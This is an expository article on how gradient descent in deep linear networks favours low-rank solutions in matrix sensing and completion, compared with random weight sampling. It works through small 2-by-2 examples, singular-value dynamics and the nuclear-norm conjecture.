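# Implicit bias of gradient descent in deep linear networks, compared with random weight sampling

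## A low-rank matrix seen through too few measurements

A deep linear network is a neural network with no nonlinear step between its layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. The whole network therefore computes a linear map, which a single matrix could also compute. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that researchers study such networks as a first step towards nonlinear ones, because splitting one matrix into several changes how training proceeds, even though it adds nothing to what the network can compute.

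Neural networks in practical use often have far more weights than training examples, so many weight settings fit the training data, and according to Vardi most of those settings do badly on new data. Yet gradient descent, which lowers the error in repeated small steps, tends to reach a setting that generalises, meaning it does well on new data too. The usual explanation is an implicit bias (or implicit regularisation), a training method's tendency to reach certain solutions over others that fit equally well, without a penalty term in the loss to produce it. Other researchers credit the network's architecture. If most of the settings that fit the data also generalise, then drawing weights at random until a draw fits should work about as well as gradient descent. Deep linear networks are simple enough for researchers to prove theorems about both explanations. The results are mixed, since random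 drawing fails in very wide networks but succeeds in some very deep ones.

### The network and its product matrix

Call the weight matrices W_1, …, W_d. The network turns an input vector v into W_d ⋯ W_1 v, which equals W v for the product matrix

W = W_d ⋯ W_2 W_1.

Predictions depend on the weights only through W. The depth d is the number of weight matrices. If W has m rows and m′ columns, and every hidden layer has the same width k, then W_1 is k by m′, W_d is m by k, and any matrices between them are k by k. This model is also called deep matrix factorisation, because training searches for a matrix by adjusting its factors.

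The singular values of a matrix W, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ 0, are the amounts by which it stretches its inputs along perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. A rank-one matrix is a single column times a single row, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such pieces. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) also uses two measures of a matrix's size. The Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values.

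A narrow hidden layer would make a low-rank W unsurprising, because a product of matrices cannot have higher rank than any of its factors. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) rule out this explanation by assuming that the hidden width k is at least the smaller of m and m′. The network is then overparameterised and can express every m by m′ matrix. In the square case with k = m, for instance, W_1 can be any matrix if every other layer is the identity. Each W also has infinitely many weight settings that produce it, because multiplying W_1 on the left by an invertible matrix and W_2 on the right by its inverse leaves W unchanged. If training produces a low-rank W, the shape of the network did not force it.

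### What the data fix and what they leave open

In matrix sensing the task is to recover an unknown matrix W* of low rank r from n linear measurements,

y_i = trace(A_i^T W*), for i = 1, …, n.

The measurement matrices A_i are known. The trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is here a compact way to multiply A_i and W* entry by entry and add the results, and ⟨A_i, W*⟩ is shorthand for it. If A_i contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the measurement is one entry of W*. When every measurement has this form, the task is matrix completion. *Exploiting the structure effectively and efficiently in low rank matrix recovery* (Cai and Wei, 2018) gives the familiar example of a recommendation system, which must fill in the ratings that users have not given. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (Razin, 2024) treats completion as an ordinary prediction problem, with the observed entries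 as the training set and the hidden entries as the test set.

Alexander and colleagues do the same for sensing in general. Their training loss is the mean squared error on the measurements,

L_train(W) = (1/n) Σ_i (⟨A_i, W⟩ − y_i)².

There are fewer measurements than entries, n < m m′, so this loss cannot determine W uniquely. Adding any matrix N with ⟨A_i, N⟩ = 0 for every i to a perfect fit gives another perfect fit. These matrices N make up the unseen directions, and at least m m′ − n of them are linearly independent. A perfect fit can differ from W* by any amount along these directions, so zero training loss alone does not explain generalisation. An explanation also needs an assumption about W* and a reason why the training method finds a fit that matches it.

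The generalisation loss measures error along the unseen directions only. Let B be a set of perpendicular, unit-length matrices that span them. Then

L_gen(W) = (1/|B|) Σ_{A in B} ⟨A, W − W*⟩².

This is the squared Frobenius norm of the unseen part of the error, divided by the number of unseen directions, so it does not depend on the choice of spanning set. Leaving out the measured directions makes the test strict, because fitting the training data does not by itself lower the test error. The main experiments of Alexander and colleagues use 5 by 5 matrices and 15 measurements, which leaves at least ten of the 25 directions unseen.

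### A matrix with one hidden entry

The smallest useful case can be worked by hand. Let W* be the 2 by 2 matrix with 1/2 in every position. Its rows are equal, so it has rank one, and its singular values are 1 and 0. Suppose the data reveal every entry except the one at the bottom right. The matrices that fit perfectly are then

```
W(x) = [ 1/2   1/2 ]
       [ 1/2    x  ]
```

with x any real number. The only unseen direction is the matrix with a 1 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, so L_gen = (x − 1/2)². The fit with x = 1/2 has a generalisation loss of zero, the fit with x = 1,000 has one of almost a million, and their training losses are both exactly zero.

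Different notions of simplicity select different values of x. The determinant of W(x) is x/2 − 1/4, which is zero only at x = 1/2, so that is the only fit of rank one. The Frobenius norm is √(3/4 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0. The nuclear norm, σ_1 + σ_2, satisfies (σ_1 + σ_2)² = ‖W‖_F² + 2|det W| for any 2 by 2 matrix. Here the right-hand side is 3/4 + x² + |x − 1/2|, which equals (x + 1/2)² for x ≥ 1/2 and 1 + (x − 1/2)² for x < 1/2. The nuclear norm is therefore smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1.

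| x | Rank | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | L_gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 2 | 0.707, 0.707 | 1.000 | 1.414 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.809, 0.309 | 0.866 | 1.118 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.309, 0.191 | 1.323 | 1.500 | 0.25 |

A network with a single weight matrix also gives x = 0. If that matrix starts at zero, each step of gradient descent changes only the three measured entries, so the hidden entry stays at zero. Vardi states the general rule for linear regression, which is that training ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting point. If x moves in a deeper network that starts near zero, the cause must be the multiplication of the layers.

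In this example, the low-rank solution also has a small nuclear norm, so we cannot tell which of the two properties a method favours. Razin uses a 2 by 2 problem with other observed values, where the two properties conflict.

### Why low rank makes up for missing measurements

A low-rank matrix has many entries but few free parameters. An m by m′ matrix of rank r has r(m + m′ − r) degrees of freedom. For a 100 by 100 matrix of rank two, that is 396, compared with 10,000 entries. *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery* (Candès and Plan, 2010) shows that no method can recover every matrix of rank r from fewer measurements than this, because two different matrices of rank at most r would then produce identical data. Cai and Wei report that for n by n matrices, 4nr − 4r² generic measurements are enough to rule out such a pair. In the same example that is 784 measurements, less than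 a tenth of the number of entries.

Most theorems ask for a sturdier condition than the absence of such pairs. The measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property (RIP) of order ρ, with a constant δ between 0 and 1, if

(1 − δ) ‖W‖_F² ≤ Σ_i ⟨A_i, W⟩² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖W‖_F²

for every matrix W of rank at most ρ. In words, the list of measurements has nearly the same size as the matrix itself, provided the matrix has low rank. No low-rank matrix can then hide among the unseen directions. Recht and colleagues use this for a very short proof that the low-rank fit is unique. Suppose that two different matrices of rank at most r both fit the data. Their difference has rank at most 2r, it is not zero, and all its measurements are zero. RIP of order 2r forbids exactly that.

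Random measurements usually satisfy RIP. Candès and Plan prove that if the entries of the A_i are independent, suitably scaled Gaussians, RIP of order r holds with high probability once the number of measurements exceeds a constant times r times the larger dimension of the matrix. This number is within a constant factor of the minimum.

A unique solution can still be hard to find. Minimising rank directly is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for the general problem is known or expected. Recht and colleagues replace rank with the nuclear norm, which makes the problem convex, and prove that the fit with the smallest nuclear norm is W* when the RIP constant of order 5r is below 1/10. Their objective explicitly favours low-rank matrices. L_train has no such term, so any bias toward low rank in a deep linear network trained on it has to arise some other way.

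Observations of single entries do not satisfy RIP. Cai and Wei point to a matrix whose only nonzero entry is in an unobserved position, so it has rank one but every measurement of it is zero. In the 2 by 2 example, this matrix is the unseen direction. Choosing three different linear measurements would still not give RIP of order two, which uniqueness at rank one requires, because any three are all zero on some nonzero 2 by 2 matrix, and that matrix has rank at most two. Theorems that assume RIP of order two or more therefore do not cover the 2 by 2 example, which is useful for checking mechanisms by hand but does not prove anything general.

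The rank-one fit is still unique in the example because of the particular W*. Rank one requires (1/2)x = (1/2)(1/2), so x = 1/2. If the three observed entries were all zero, every x would give a matrix of rank at most one, and nobody could recover the hidden entry. Theorems on matrix completion exclude such cases by requiring incoherence, which Cai and Wei define as a limit on how far the matrix's singular directions concentrate on a few rows or columns. The singular directions of the matrix of halves are spread evenly across its rows and columns.

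### Gradient descent, and guessing

Two procedures for finding a fit are under comparison. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and repeats the update

W_j ← W_j − η ∂L_train/∂W_j

for all layers at once, with a small step size η. The starting weights must be small but not zero: with two or more layers all at zero, every derivative is zero and nothing moves. Although L_train is a convex function of W, it is not convex in the weights. In a network of depth two, flipping the sign of both layers leaves the product unchanged, yet the midpoint between the two settings has all weights at zero and fits nothing. So even convergence to a perfect fit needs an argument, apart from the matter of which fit it is.

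Guess and Check draws all of a network's weights at once from a fixed distribution, the prior, and computes the training loss. It repeats this, without using derivatives, until the loss is below a threshold ε_train, and returns the first draw that passes. Alexander and colleagues use priors in which the weights are independent and symmetric around zero, with Kaiming scaling, which makes the variance of a layer's weights inversely proportional to the layer's input size so that signals keep their magnitude as the width grows.

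The weights that Guess and Check accepts are a single draw from the posterior, which is the prior conditioned on fitting the data. Let p be the prior probability that a draw fits the data, and let q be the prior probability that it fits the data and also belongs to some set S, such as the settings that generalise well. The accepted draw lies in S with probability q + (1 − p)q + (1 − p)²q + … = q/p, which is the posterior probability of S. The procedure needs 1/p draws on average. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that this number grows quickly with the size of the training set, so nobody proposes the procedure as a practical way to train. It is useful as a control because it uses the same network and data as gradient descent, and any generalisation it achieves cannot come from following gradients.

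The volume hypothesis is the claim that this control would do well because weight settings that generalise well have much more volume than settings that do not. Alexander and colleagues define the volume of a set of weight settings as its posterior probability. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use the same name for the idea that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of regions in weight space are the main influence on which networks gradient descent produces. Alexander and colleagues' version concerns only random draws, so it could be false for a network even if gradient descent generalises well there.

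Pakman and colleagues fairly object to treating volume as a basic explanation, because whether a weight setting generalises depends on the target as well as on the training data. The three observed halves could equally have come from a matrix with 7 in the fourth position, and a posterior concentrated near x = 1/2 would then generalise terribly. They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions more often than complicated ones. In matrix sensing, the assumption that W* has low rank provides the needed information about the target. For the 2 by 2 example, the hypothesis is then that among random weight settings whose product has three entries close to 1/2, the fourth is usually close to 1/2 as well.

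## How gradient descent moves the product of the layers

Gradient descent updates the layers, and their product, the matrix W, changes only as a result. Predictions depend only on W, so any preference for low rank must come from how updates to the layers change W. For very small steps and a suitable initialization, the change in W is given exactly by an equation that doesn't contain the individual layers.

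Write G for the gradient of L_train with respect to W, the matrix of derivatives that gradient descent would follow if W were a single layer. The chain rule then gives the gradient for each layer, in the form from which Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, start their analysis:

∂L_train/∂W_j = (W_d ⋯ W_{j+1})^T G (W_{j−1} ⋯ W_1)^T.

The gradient for each layer depends on all the other layers. Suppose the network has two layers and each is a single number, so that W = w_2 w_1. If G is the derivative of the loss with respect to W, the derivative for w_1 is w_2 G and the derivative for w_2 is w_1 G, so each weight moves at a speed proportional to the size of the other. Two weights near zero move slowly, even when the error is large, and they speed up as they grow.

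The derivation uses gradient flow, which replaces the repeated small steps with the differential equation dW_j/dt = −∂L_train/∂W_j. (In expressions such as dW/dt the letter d marks a derivative. Elsewhere it is the depth.)

### Balanced layers stay balanced

Adjacent layers are balanced if W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^T. For layers that are single numbers, this means that they have the same magnitude. Gradient flow preserves the relation, and the proof takes three lines. Multiply the gradient for layer j+1 on the left by W_{j+1}^T, and multiply the gradient for layer j on the right by W_j^T. Both products equal (W_d ⋯ W_{j+1})^T G (W_j ⋯ W_1)^T, so

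W_{j+1}^T (dW_{j+1}/dt) = (dW_j/dt) W_j^T.

If we add the transpose of each side to that side, the left becomes the rate of change of W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1}, and the right becomes the rate of change of W_j W_j^T. The difference between these two matrices is therefore constant throughout training for any differentiable loss, so if it starts at zero, it stays zero.

Some starting points satisfy the relation exactly, such as square layers that all equal the same multiple of the identity, but independent random weights do not. If the random weights are small, both sides of the relation start close to zero, and so does their difference. The difference stays the same size while the layers grow, so the relation holds approximately. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, rely on this approximation for the usual near-zero start. In their experiments,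 the layers are 100 by 100 and the weights have a standard deviation of 0.001, so the entries of the difference are typically around 0.00001.

Real training takes finite steps, which disturb the balance only slightly. When the network has two layers, each a single number, one step of size η multiplies the gap w_2² − w_1² by 1 − η²G². Chou and colleagues prove a relation of the same form for single-number layers at every depth, when one layer starts at a different value from the rest. Each step changes the gap by an amount of order η², and shrinks it if the steps are small enough.

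### The equation for W

By the product rule, dW/dt is a sum with one term for each layer:

dW/dt = −Σ_j (W_d ⋯ W_{j+1})(W_d ⋯ W_{j+1})^T G (W_{j−1} ⋯ W_1)^T(W_{j−1} ⋯ W_1).

Balancedness makes it possible to write the factors around G in terms of W. At depth two, W W^T = W_2 W_1 W_1^T W_2^T. Replacing W_1 W_1^T with W_2^T W_2 turns this into (W_2 W_2^T)², so W_2 W_2^T is the square root of W W^T. Repeating the replacement in a deeper network gives the general end-to-end equation,

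dW/dt = −Σ_{j=1}^{d} (W W^T)^((d−j)/d) G (W^T W)^((j−1)/d).

In 2018, Arora, Cohen and Hazan derived the equation for how gradient descent moves the product W, and Arora and colleagues build their analysis on it. Taking a fractional power of W W^T raises each singular value to that power and leaves the singular vectors (the perpendicular directions that belong to the singular values) unchanged.

The equation is easiest to read in terms of the singular vectors of W. Let u_a be the output direction and v_b the input direction that belong to the singular values σ_a and σ_b. The gradient has a component u_a^T G v_b along this pair, and the network multiplies that component by

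Σ_{j=1}^{d} σ_a^(2(d−j)/d) σ_b^(2(j−1)/d).

With one layer, the multiplier is 1 for every pair, and W follows its own gradient. With two layers, the multiplier is σ_a + σ_b, so a gradient component of a given size changes W a lot along directions where W is already large and hardly at all along pairs of directions where W is close to zero.

This answers a question left over from the 2 by 2 matrix of halves with one hidden entry, namely why the hidden entry moves at all. Take half the sum of squared errors as the loss, which only alters the speed of training. Start both layers of a two-layer network at the same small multiple of the identity, so that W starts at ε times the identity. W stays symmetric, and the equation becomes dW/dt = −(W G + G W). Call the top-left entry a, the two off-diagonal entries b, and the hidden entry x. The entry of G at the hidden position is always zero, but with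 two layers

dx/dt = 2b(1/2 − b),

so x rises whenever b lies between 0 and 1/2. The error on the neighbouring entries moves the hidden one.

At a perfect fit, x equals 1/2 + 2 det W, so x stops near 1/2 if the determinant stays small. The determinant grows at a rate of 1 − 2a, which is never above 1, while the larger eigenvalue of W at first grows at a rate of 1.618. Starting from ε = 0.001, the determinant is still below 0.0001 when the larger eigenvalue approaches its final size. Integrating the equations numerically gives a final x of about 0.5001. With a single weight matrix, x would have stayed at 0.001.

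### How fast each singular value grows

A singular value satisfies σ_r = u_r^T W v_r. The vectors u_r and v_r have constant length, so their turning contributes nothing to the rate of change of σ_r, which is therefore u_r^T (dW/dt) v_r. In the end-to-end equation, each of the d terms contributes the same power of σ_r, because the exponents 2(d−j)/d and 2(j−1)/d always add up to 2 − 2/d. The result is the law that Arora and colleagues prove:

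dσ_r/dt = −d σ_r^(2−2/d) · u_r^T G v_r.

The last factor is the component of the loss gradient along u_r v_r^T, which is the same at any depth for a given W. Depth enters only through the factor in front. At depth one, the exponent is zero and the factor equals 1, so the size of a singular value has no effect on its speed. At depth two, the speed is proportional to the singular value. The exponent is 4/3 at depth three and 3/2 at depth four, and it approaches 2 as depth increases. If one singular value is a hundred times another and the gradient component is the same for both, the larger one moves 100 times as fast at depth two, 464 times as fast at depth three and 1,000 times as fast at depth four.

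For depth two or more, the law also implies that a singular value of exactly zero stays at zero and that a positive one never reaches zero in finite time. Under these assumptions, the exact rank of W therefore doesn't change during training. Training can, however, produce a matrix with a few large singular values and the rest staying close to zero, which is what "low rank" means for a trained network.

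### A strong and a weak direction

Full observation is the simplest setting in which to see the consequences. If the data reveal every entry of W* and the loss is half the squared Frobenius distance, then G = W − W*. Suppose also that W starts with the same singular vectors as W*. They then stay fixed, and each singular value follows its own equation. For a target singular value s, and with the constant factor d absorbed into the unit of time, the equation is

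dσ/dt = σ^(2−2/d) (s − σ).

A mode is a pair of singular vectors, and its target strength is the corresponding singular value of W*. Suppose one mode has target strength 1 and another has 0.5, and both start at 0.001. The table shows the size of the weaker mode when the stronger one reaches 0.5.

| Depth | Factor in front | Weaker mode | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 2 | σ | 0.030 | 6.9 |
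| 3 | σ^(4/3) | 0.0062 | 27 |
| 4 | σ^(3/2) | 0.0038 | 62 |
| Limit of large depth | σ² | 0.0020 | 1,005 |

With one layer, both modes are halfway to their targets at the same moment. With two layers, the weaker mode has covered 6% of the distance when the stronger mode is halfway, and with three layers about 1%. W is then almost rank one, although the target has rank two.

The depth-two figure follows from exponential growth. While a mode is far below its target, it grows roughly like e^(st), so in the time the stronger mode takes to grow by a factor of 1/σ_0, the weaker one grows by the square root of that factor. It ends up near √σ_0, which is 0.032 for σ_0 = 0.001. Making it ten times smaller requires a starting value a hundred times smaller. From depth three on, growth near zero is slower than exponential, and both modes spend most of the time close to their starting values. When the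 stronger mode begins to rise sharply, the weaker one is about 2^(d/(d−2)) times its starting value, which is eight times at depth three, four times at depth four and twice as depth goes to infinity. The figures in the table are slightly lower at depths three and four because these multiples are exact only as the starting value approaches zero.

The comparison starts the product at the same size for both depths, which favours neither, but the individual weights start at different sizes. A product of 0.001 requires weights of 0.032 in a two-layer network and 0.1 in a three-layer one.

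Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found exact solutions for deep linear networks of this kind in 2013. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, adapt their result to the equation above. At depth two the solution is

σ(t) = σ_0 s e^(st) / (σ_0(e^(st) − 1) + s),

an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off at s. Modes with larger targets rise earlier.

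Gissin and colleagues call the learning of two modes incremental if, at some moment, the stronger one has almost reached its target while the weaker one has hardly begun. They then look for the largest starting value that allows this. This limit depends on the ratio between the two targets, much more strongly at depth two than at greater depths. If "almost" means 90% of the target and "hardly" means 10%, solving the equation for targets of 1 and 0.5 gives a limit of 0.00034 at depth two and 0.0072 at depth three, so the start of 0.001 in the table is small enough only for the deeper network. For targets of 1 and 0.91, the limits are about 2 × 10^−21 and 0.00008, which means that the starting weights in each layer must be below about 4 × 10^−11 at depth two and 0.04 at depth three.

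Their theorem gives the starting size needed to learn the modes one after another, for a general ratio r between the targets. As r approaches 1, this size shrinks exponentially in 1/(r − 1) with two layers, but only as a power of r − 1 with three or more. A second theorem shows that the exponential requirement for two layers also holds when gradient descent takes finite steps. Two-layer networks can therefore learn modes one after another, but at ordinary starting sizes they do so clearly only when the modes differ greatly in strength.

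### Stages of low rank during training

Chou and colleagues analyze the actual iterations of gradient descent at any depth d and give explicit constants. They assume full observation, a symmetric target and layers that all start at α times the identity. The step size must be below 1/((3d − 2)M^(2d−2)), where M is the larger of α and the d-th root of the target's largest eigenvalue in magnitude. For a two-layer network and a largest eigenvalue of 10, this limit is 0.025. When α is small and the depth is at least three, the number of steps before an eigenvalue of W starts to grow rapidly is roughly inversely proportional to the matching eigenvalue of the target.

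They express this in terms of the effective rank, which is the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value. It equals the ordinary rank if all nonzero singular values are equal and is smaller otherwise. In one example, they fit a 200 by 200 target of rank three, with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, using two layers, α = 0.01 and a step size of 0.01. At the start all singular values of W are equal, so the effective rank is 200. It drops to 1 within a few steps and then climbs to plateaus at 1.5 and 1.6. The values 1, 1.5 and 1.6 are the effective ranks of the best rank-one, rank-two and rank-three approximations to the target, since 10/10 = 1, 15/10 = 1.5 and 16/10 = 1.6. For each approximation, the theorems give a time window in which W has nearly the same effective rank. A window can be empty if two neighbouring eigenvalues are too close, for the same reason that nearly equal modes do not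 separate in the calculation above.

The plateaus also appear outside the assumptions of the theorems. Chou and colleagues stacked 100 images of the handwritten digit one into a matrix, added heavy noise and trained networks of depth one to four, starting from random weights instead of identity matrices. In the networks with two or more layers, W had low effective rank for a time and the digits looked clean, but the networks later fit the noise. The depth-one network, a single matrix, had high effective rank throughout and never removed the noise. Deeper networks reached the clean stage earlier, but shallower ones had a wider range of good stopping times.

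Both the theorems and the image experiment assume that training stops early. With full observation there is only one perfect fit, so gradient flow that reaches zero loss must end at W*, whatever its rank, and Chou and colleagues remark that this can hardly be called regularisation. The order in which modes appear affects the final solution only when several solutions fit the data perfectly. If the first few modes bring the loss to zero, G also becomes zero and the remaining modes stay where they are.

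An example with a single measurement shows this. Arora and colleagues analyse the loss (⟨A, W⟩ − y)²/2, assuming that the singular vectors have stopped moving. Let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1/2, let y = 1, and start W at 0.001 times the identity. W then stays diagonal, with entries a and b, and every pair with a + b/2 = 1 fits the measurement exactly. The gradient of the loss with respect to a is always twice the gradient with respect to b. With a single weight matrix, a and b change in that proportion and end near 0.80 and 0.40. With two layers, b grows only as the square root of a, and training ends near a = 0.984 and b = 0.031. With three layers, it ends near 0.997 and 0.006. At depth three, b could never exceed 0.008, eight times its starting value, even if a larger y made a grow without limit. The deeper networks come close to the rank-one fit a = 1, b = 0. As with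 the matrix of halves, this fit also has the smallest nuclear norm.

### When the assumptions fail

The singular-value law requires gradient flow and an exactly balanced start. Chou and colleagues show that when every layer starts at α times the identity and the target has a negative eigenvalue, gradient descent drives the corresponding eigenvalue of W to zero and leaves it there. This follows from the rule that singular values cannot pass through zero. If one layer starts at a slightly smaller multiple of the identity than the others, the eigenvalue first falls close to zero, then one layer changes sign and W recovers the negative value. Chou and colleagues consider the original failure a pathological case that hardly occurs in practice. A small departure from balance is therefore harmless for the growth of positive modes but can change the final matrix.

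The two-mode calculation assumes that W starts with the singular vectors of its target, which the law does not require. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2023) removes that assumption for full observation. Each layer starts at ε times an arbitrary orthogonal matrix, which is balanced if the layers are square but need not line up with the target. If the target has rank r, all learning takes place in a subspace of dimension 2r within each layer. For a three-layer network of 30 by 30 matrices and a rank-three target, that subspace has dimension six, and the other 24 singular values in each layer keep their singular vectors. Without a penalty on the weights, each step multiplies those 24 by 1 − ηρ^(2(d−1)), where ρ is their common value. At ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the first step shrinks them by one part in a million. The theorem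 covers discrete steps of any size, so for this start learning is restricted to a few directions even without the idealisation of gradient flow.

Partial observation is harder to analyze, because G = W − W* no longer holds and the singular vectors of W generally turn during training. For the matrix with one hidden entry, the leading eigenvector of W points along (0.85, 0.53) early in training, because the gradient is zero at the hidden position. By the end it points along (0.71, 0.71), the direction of the matrix of halves, so an equation that kept the early direction fixed would predict the wrong matrix.

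Arora and colleagues also derive equations for how the singular vectors rotate. Two singular vectors rotate into each other most readily when their singular values are nearly equal. They also prove that, if the product starts with distinct, nonzero singular values, its singular vectors can be stationary only when they align with those of G. In their matrix completion experiments with two layers, the components of G that pair matching singular vectors of W were much larger than the rest while W was moving, which is consistent with training aligning the two sets of vectors. The vectors can still move after they align, because G changes as W changes. The law for the singular values remains exact at every instant, but under partial observation it gives the speed of each singular value only once the current singular vectors are known, and it does not by itself determine which perfect fit training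 will reach.

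## Which kind of simplicity gradient descent prefers

Researchers have tried to predict which perfect fit training will reach by looking for a quantity that the final matrix minimises among all perfect fits. For a single weight matrix that starts at zero, training minimises the Frobenius norm. For two or more layers, the main candidates are the nuclear norm and the rank, but the matrix of halves cannot be used to distinguish between them.

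### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In 2017 Suriya Gunasekar and co-authors observed that two-layer networks trained with small steps from a start near zero tended to find low-rank matrices, even when nothing limited the rank. They conjectured that, among the matrices that fit the data perfectly, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest nuclear norm. Their formal conjecture covers symmetric products W = U U^T, whose eigenvalues cannot be negative. Gradient flow starts at α times a fixed matrix with positive eigenvalues and runs until it converges, and the conjecture concerns the limit of these endpoints as α shrinks to zero. They conjectured that if this limit exists and fits the data, no other fit without negative eigenvalues has a smaller nuclear norm.

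They proved it for symmetric measurement matrices that commute, meaning that A_i A_j = A_j A_i for every pair. Such matrices share a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. If W starts at α times the identity, it keeps those eigenvectors throughout training, and each eigenvalue λ_j grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to itself. Its logarithm is therefore

log λ_j = log α + Σ_i s_i a_ij,

where a_ij is the j-th eigenvalue of A_i and s_i is the error on measurement i, accumulated over training. Dividing by log(1/α) and writing ν_i for s_i / log(1/α) gives

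Σ_i ν_i a_ij = 1 + log λ_j / log(1/α).

As α shrinks, the right-hand side approaches 1 for every eigenvalue that stays positive, and its limit is at most 1 for the others. Take any other fit without negative eigenvalues, and let z_j be its diagonal entries in the shared basis. Its nuclear norm is Σ_j z_j, which in the limit is at least Σ_j z_j Σ_i ν_i a_ij = Σ_i ν_i y_i. The nuclear norm of the matrix that gradient flow finds equals Σ_i ν_i y_i in the limit, so no other such fit has a smaller one.

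The proof depends on the eigenvectors staying fixed, which they do when the measurements commute. Measurements of single entries generally do not commute, so the proof does not cover most matrix completion problems. In 2019 Arora and colleagues disagreed with Gunasekar and co-authors, conjecturing that for every norm there is some set of observed entries for which gradient descent from a small initialisation does not reach the fit that minimises that norm.

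### A completion problem in which every norm diverges

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved a stronger statement with a single 2 by 2 problem. The off-diagonal entries are both 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry is hidden:

```
W(x) = [ x   1 ]
       [ 1   0 ]
```

The determinant is −1 for every x, so every perfect fit has rank two. The singular values multiply to 1 and differ by |x|, so |x| determines both.

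| x | σ_1 | σ_2 | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 2.236 |
| 10 | 10.099 | 0.099 | 10.198 |
| 100 | 100.010 | 0.010 | 100.020 |

The matrix's smaller singular value is its distance to the nearest rank-one matrix. A method can approach rank one only by sending x to plus or minus infinity, whereas it must keep x within a bounded interval to come close to minimising a norm. The nuclear and Frobenius norms are smallest at x = 0.

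Gradient flow from a balanced start sends x to infinity whenever the determinant of W is positive at the start. Singular values that start above zero never reach zero in finite time, so the determinant never reaches zero either and cannot change sign. Throughout training, then,

W_11 W_22 > W_12 W_21.

As the loss falls, the right-hand side approaches 1 and W_22 approaches 0, so the hidden entry W_11 has to grow without limit. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, a loss of 0.00005 means that each observed entry is off by at most 0.01. W_11 is then at least 0.99²/0.01, or about 98. Every norm of W grows with W_11, because the triangle inequality implies that a norm is at least a fixed multiple of |W_11| minus a bounded amount. Razin and Cohen extend the argument to quasi-norms, which satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor. They also bound the distance between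 W and the nearest rank-one matrix by about 4.2 times the square root of the loss.

If the weights are drawn symmetrically around zero, the starting determinant is positive with probability one half, because changing the sign of one row in one layer changes the determinant's sign and gives an equally likely draw. Starting with smaller weights does not change this probability, so the theorem does not cover half of the starts.

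It also assumes that the loss reaches zero in the limit. Razin and Cohen prove that it does for two layers whose product starts at a multiple of the identity, and they observed it in experiments at other depths. The hidden entry diverges slowly. For two equal layers started near zero, the equations for W imply that it grows roughly as the cube root of 6t, so it takes about 170,000 units of time to reach 100. In the experiments, with both balanced and unbalanced random starts, the hidden entry grew as the loss fell, most clearly in networks with three or more layers.

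The formal conjecture applies only when the limit exists, so it does not cover this problem, which has no finite answer. Replacing the observed 0 with a small positive number c gives a finite rank-one fit, x = 1/c. For c below 1, the fit with the smallest nuclear norm is x = c. At c = 0.1, the rank-one fit has x = 10 and a nuclear norm of 10.1, while the smallest possible nuclear norm is 2, at x = 0.1. A positive determinant at the start still forces x to be at least 10. For c of 1 or more, minimizing rank and minimizing nuclear norm select the same matrix. The matrix of halves lies on this boundary because its observed diagonal entry equals its off-diagonal entries. With a slightly smaller diagonal entry, the two criteria would have selected different matrices.

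### Adding one rank at a time

Rank fits these examples better than any norm does, but gradient descent has no means of searching over all matrices of a given rank. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, describe what it does instead as an algorithm, which they call greedy low-rank learning. It builds W = U U^T by adding columns to U, starting from W = 0, and repeats three steps:

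1. Compute −G, the negative gradient of the loss at the current W, and find the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Adding a small rank-one piece along this eigenvector lowers the loss fastest.
2. Append a tiny multiple of the eigenvector to U as a new column, and train all columns by gradient descent until they stop moving.
3. Stop if −G has no positive eigenvalue left, because W then minimises the loss among matrices without negative eigenvalues. Otherwise, add another column.

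Gradient flow on a full-size U behaves the same way when it starts close enough to zero. Near zero the gradient is almost constant, so the part of U along the i-th eigenvector of −G, with eigenvalue μ_i, grows like e^(μ_i t). By the time the leading part is large enough to change the gradient, the others are negligible beside it, and W is almost rank one. Different small initializations therefore merge into one path. If that path leads to a rank-one matrix that does not fit the data, training slows down there and then leaves along the leading eigenvector of the new −G. The smaller the initialization, the longer training stays near each intermediate matrix.

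For the matrix of halves, training turns the first column to the direction of the correct rank-one matrix, and greedy low-rank learning then stops. Rank-one matrix pursuit, an older greedy method, never changes a direction after choosing it and refits only the coefficients, so it could not fit these data at rank one. In experiments by Li and colleagues with low-rank targets, greedy low-rank learning generalised better than matrix pursuit.

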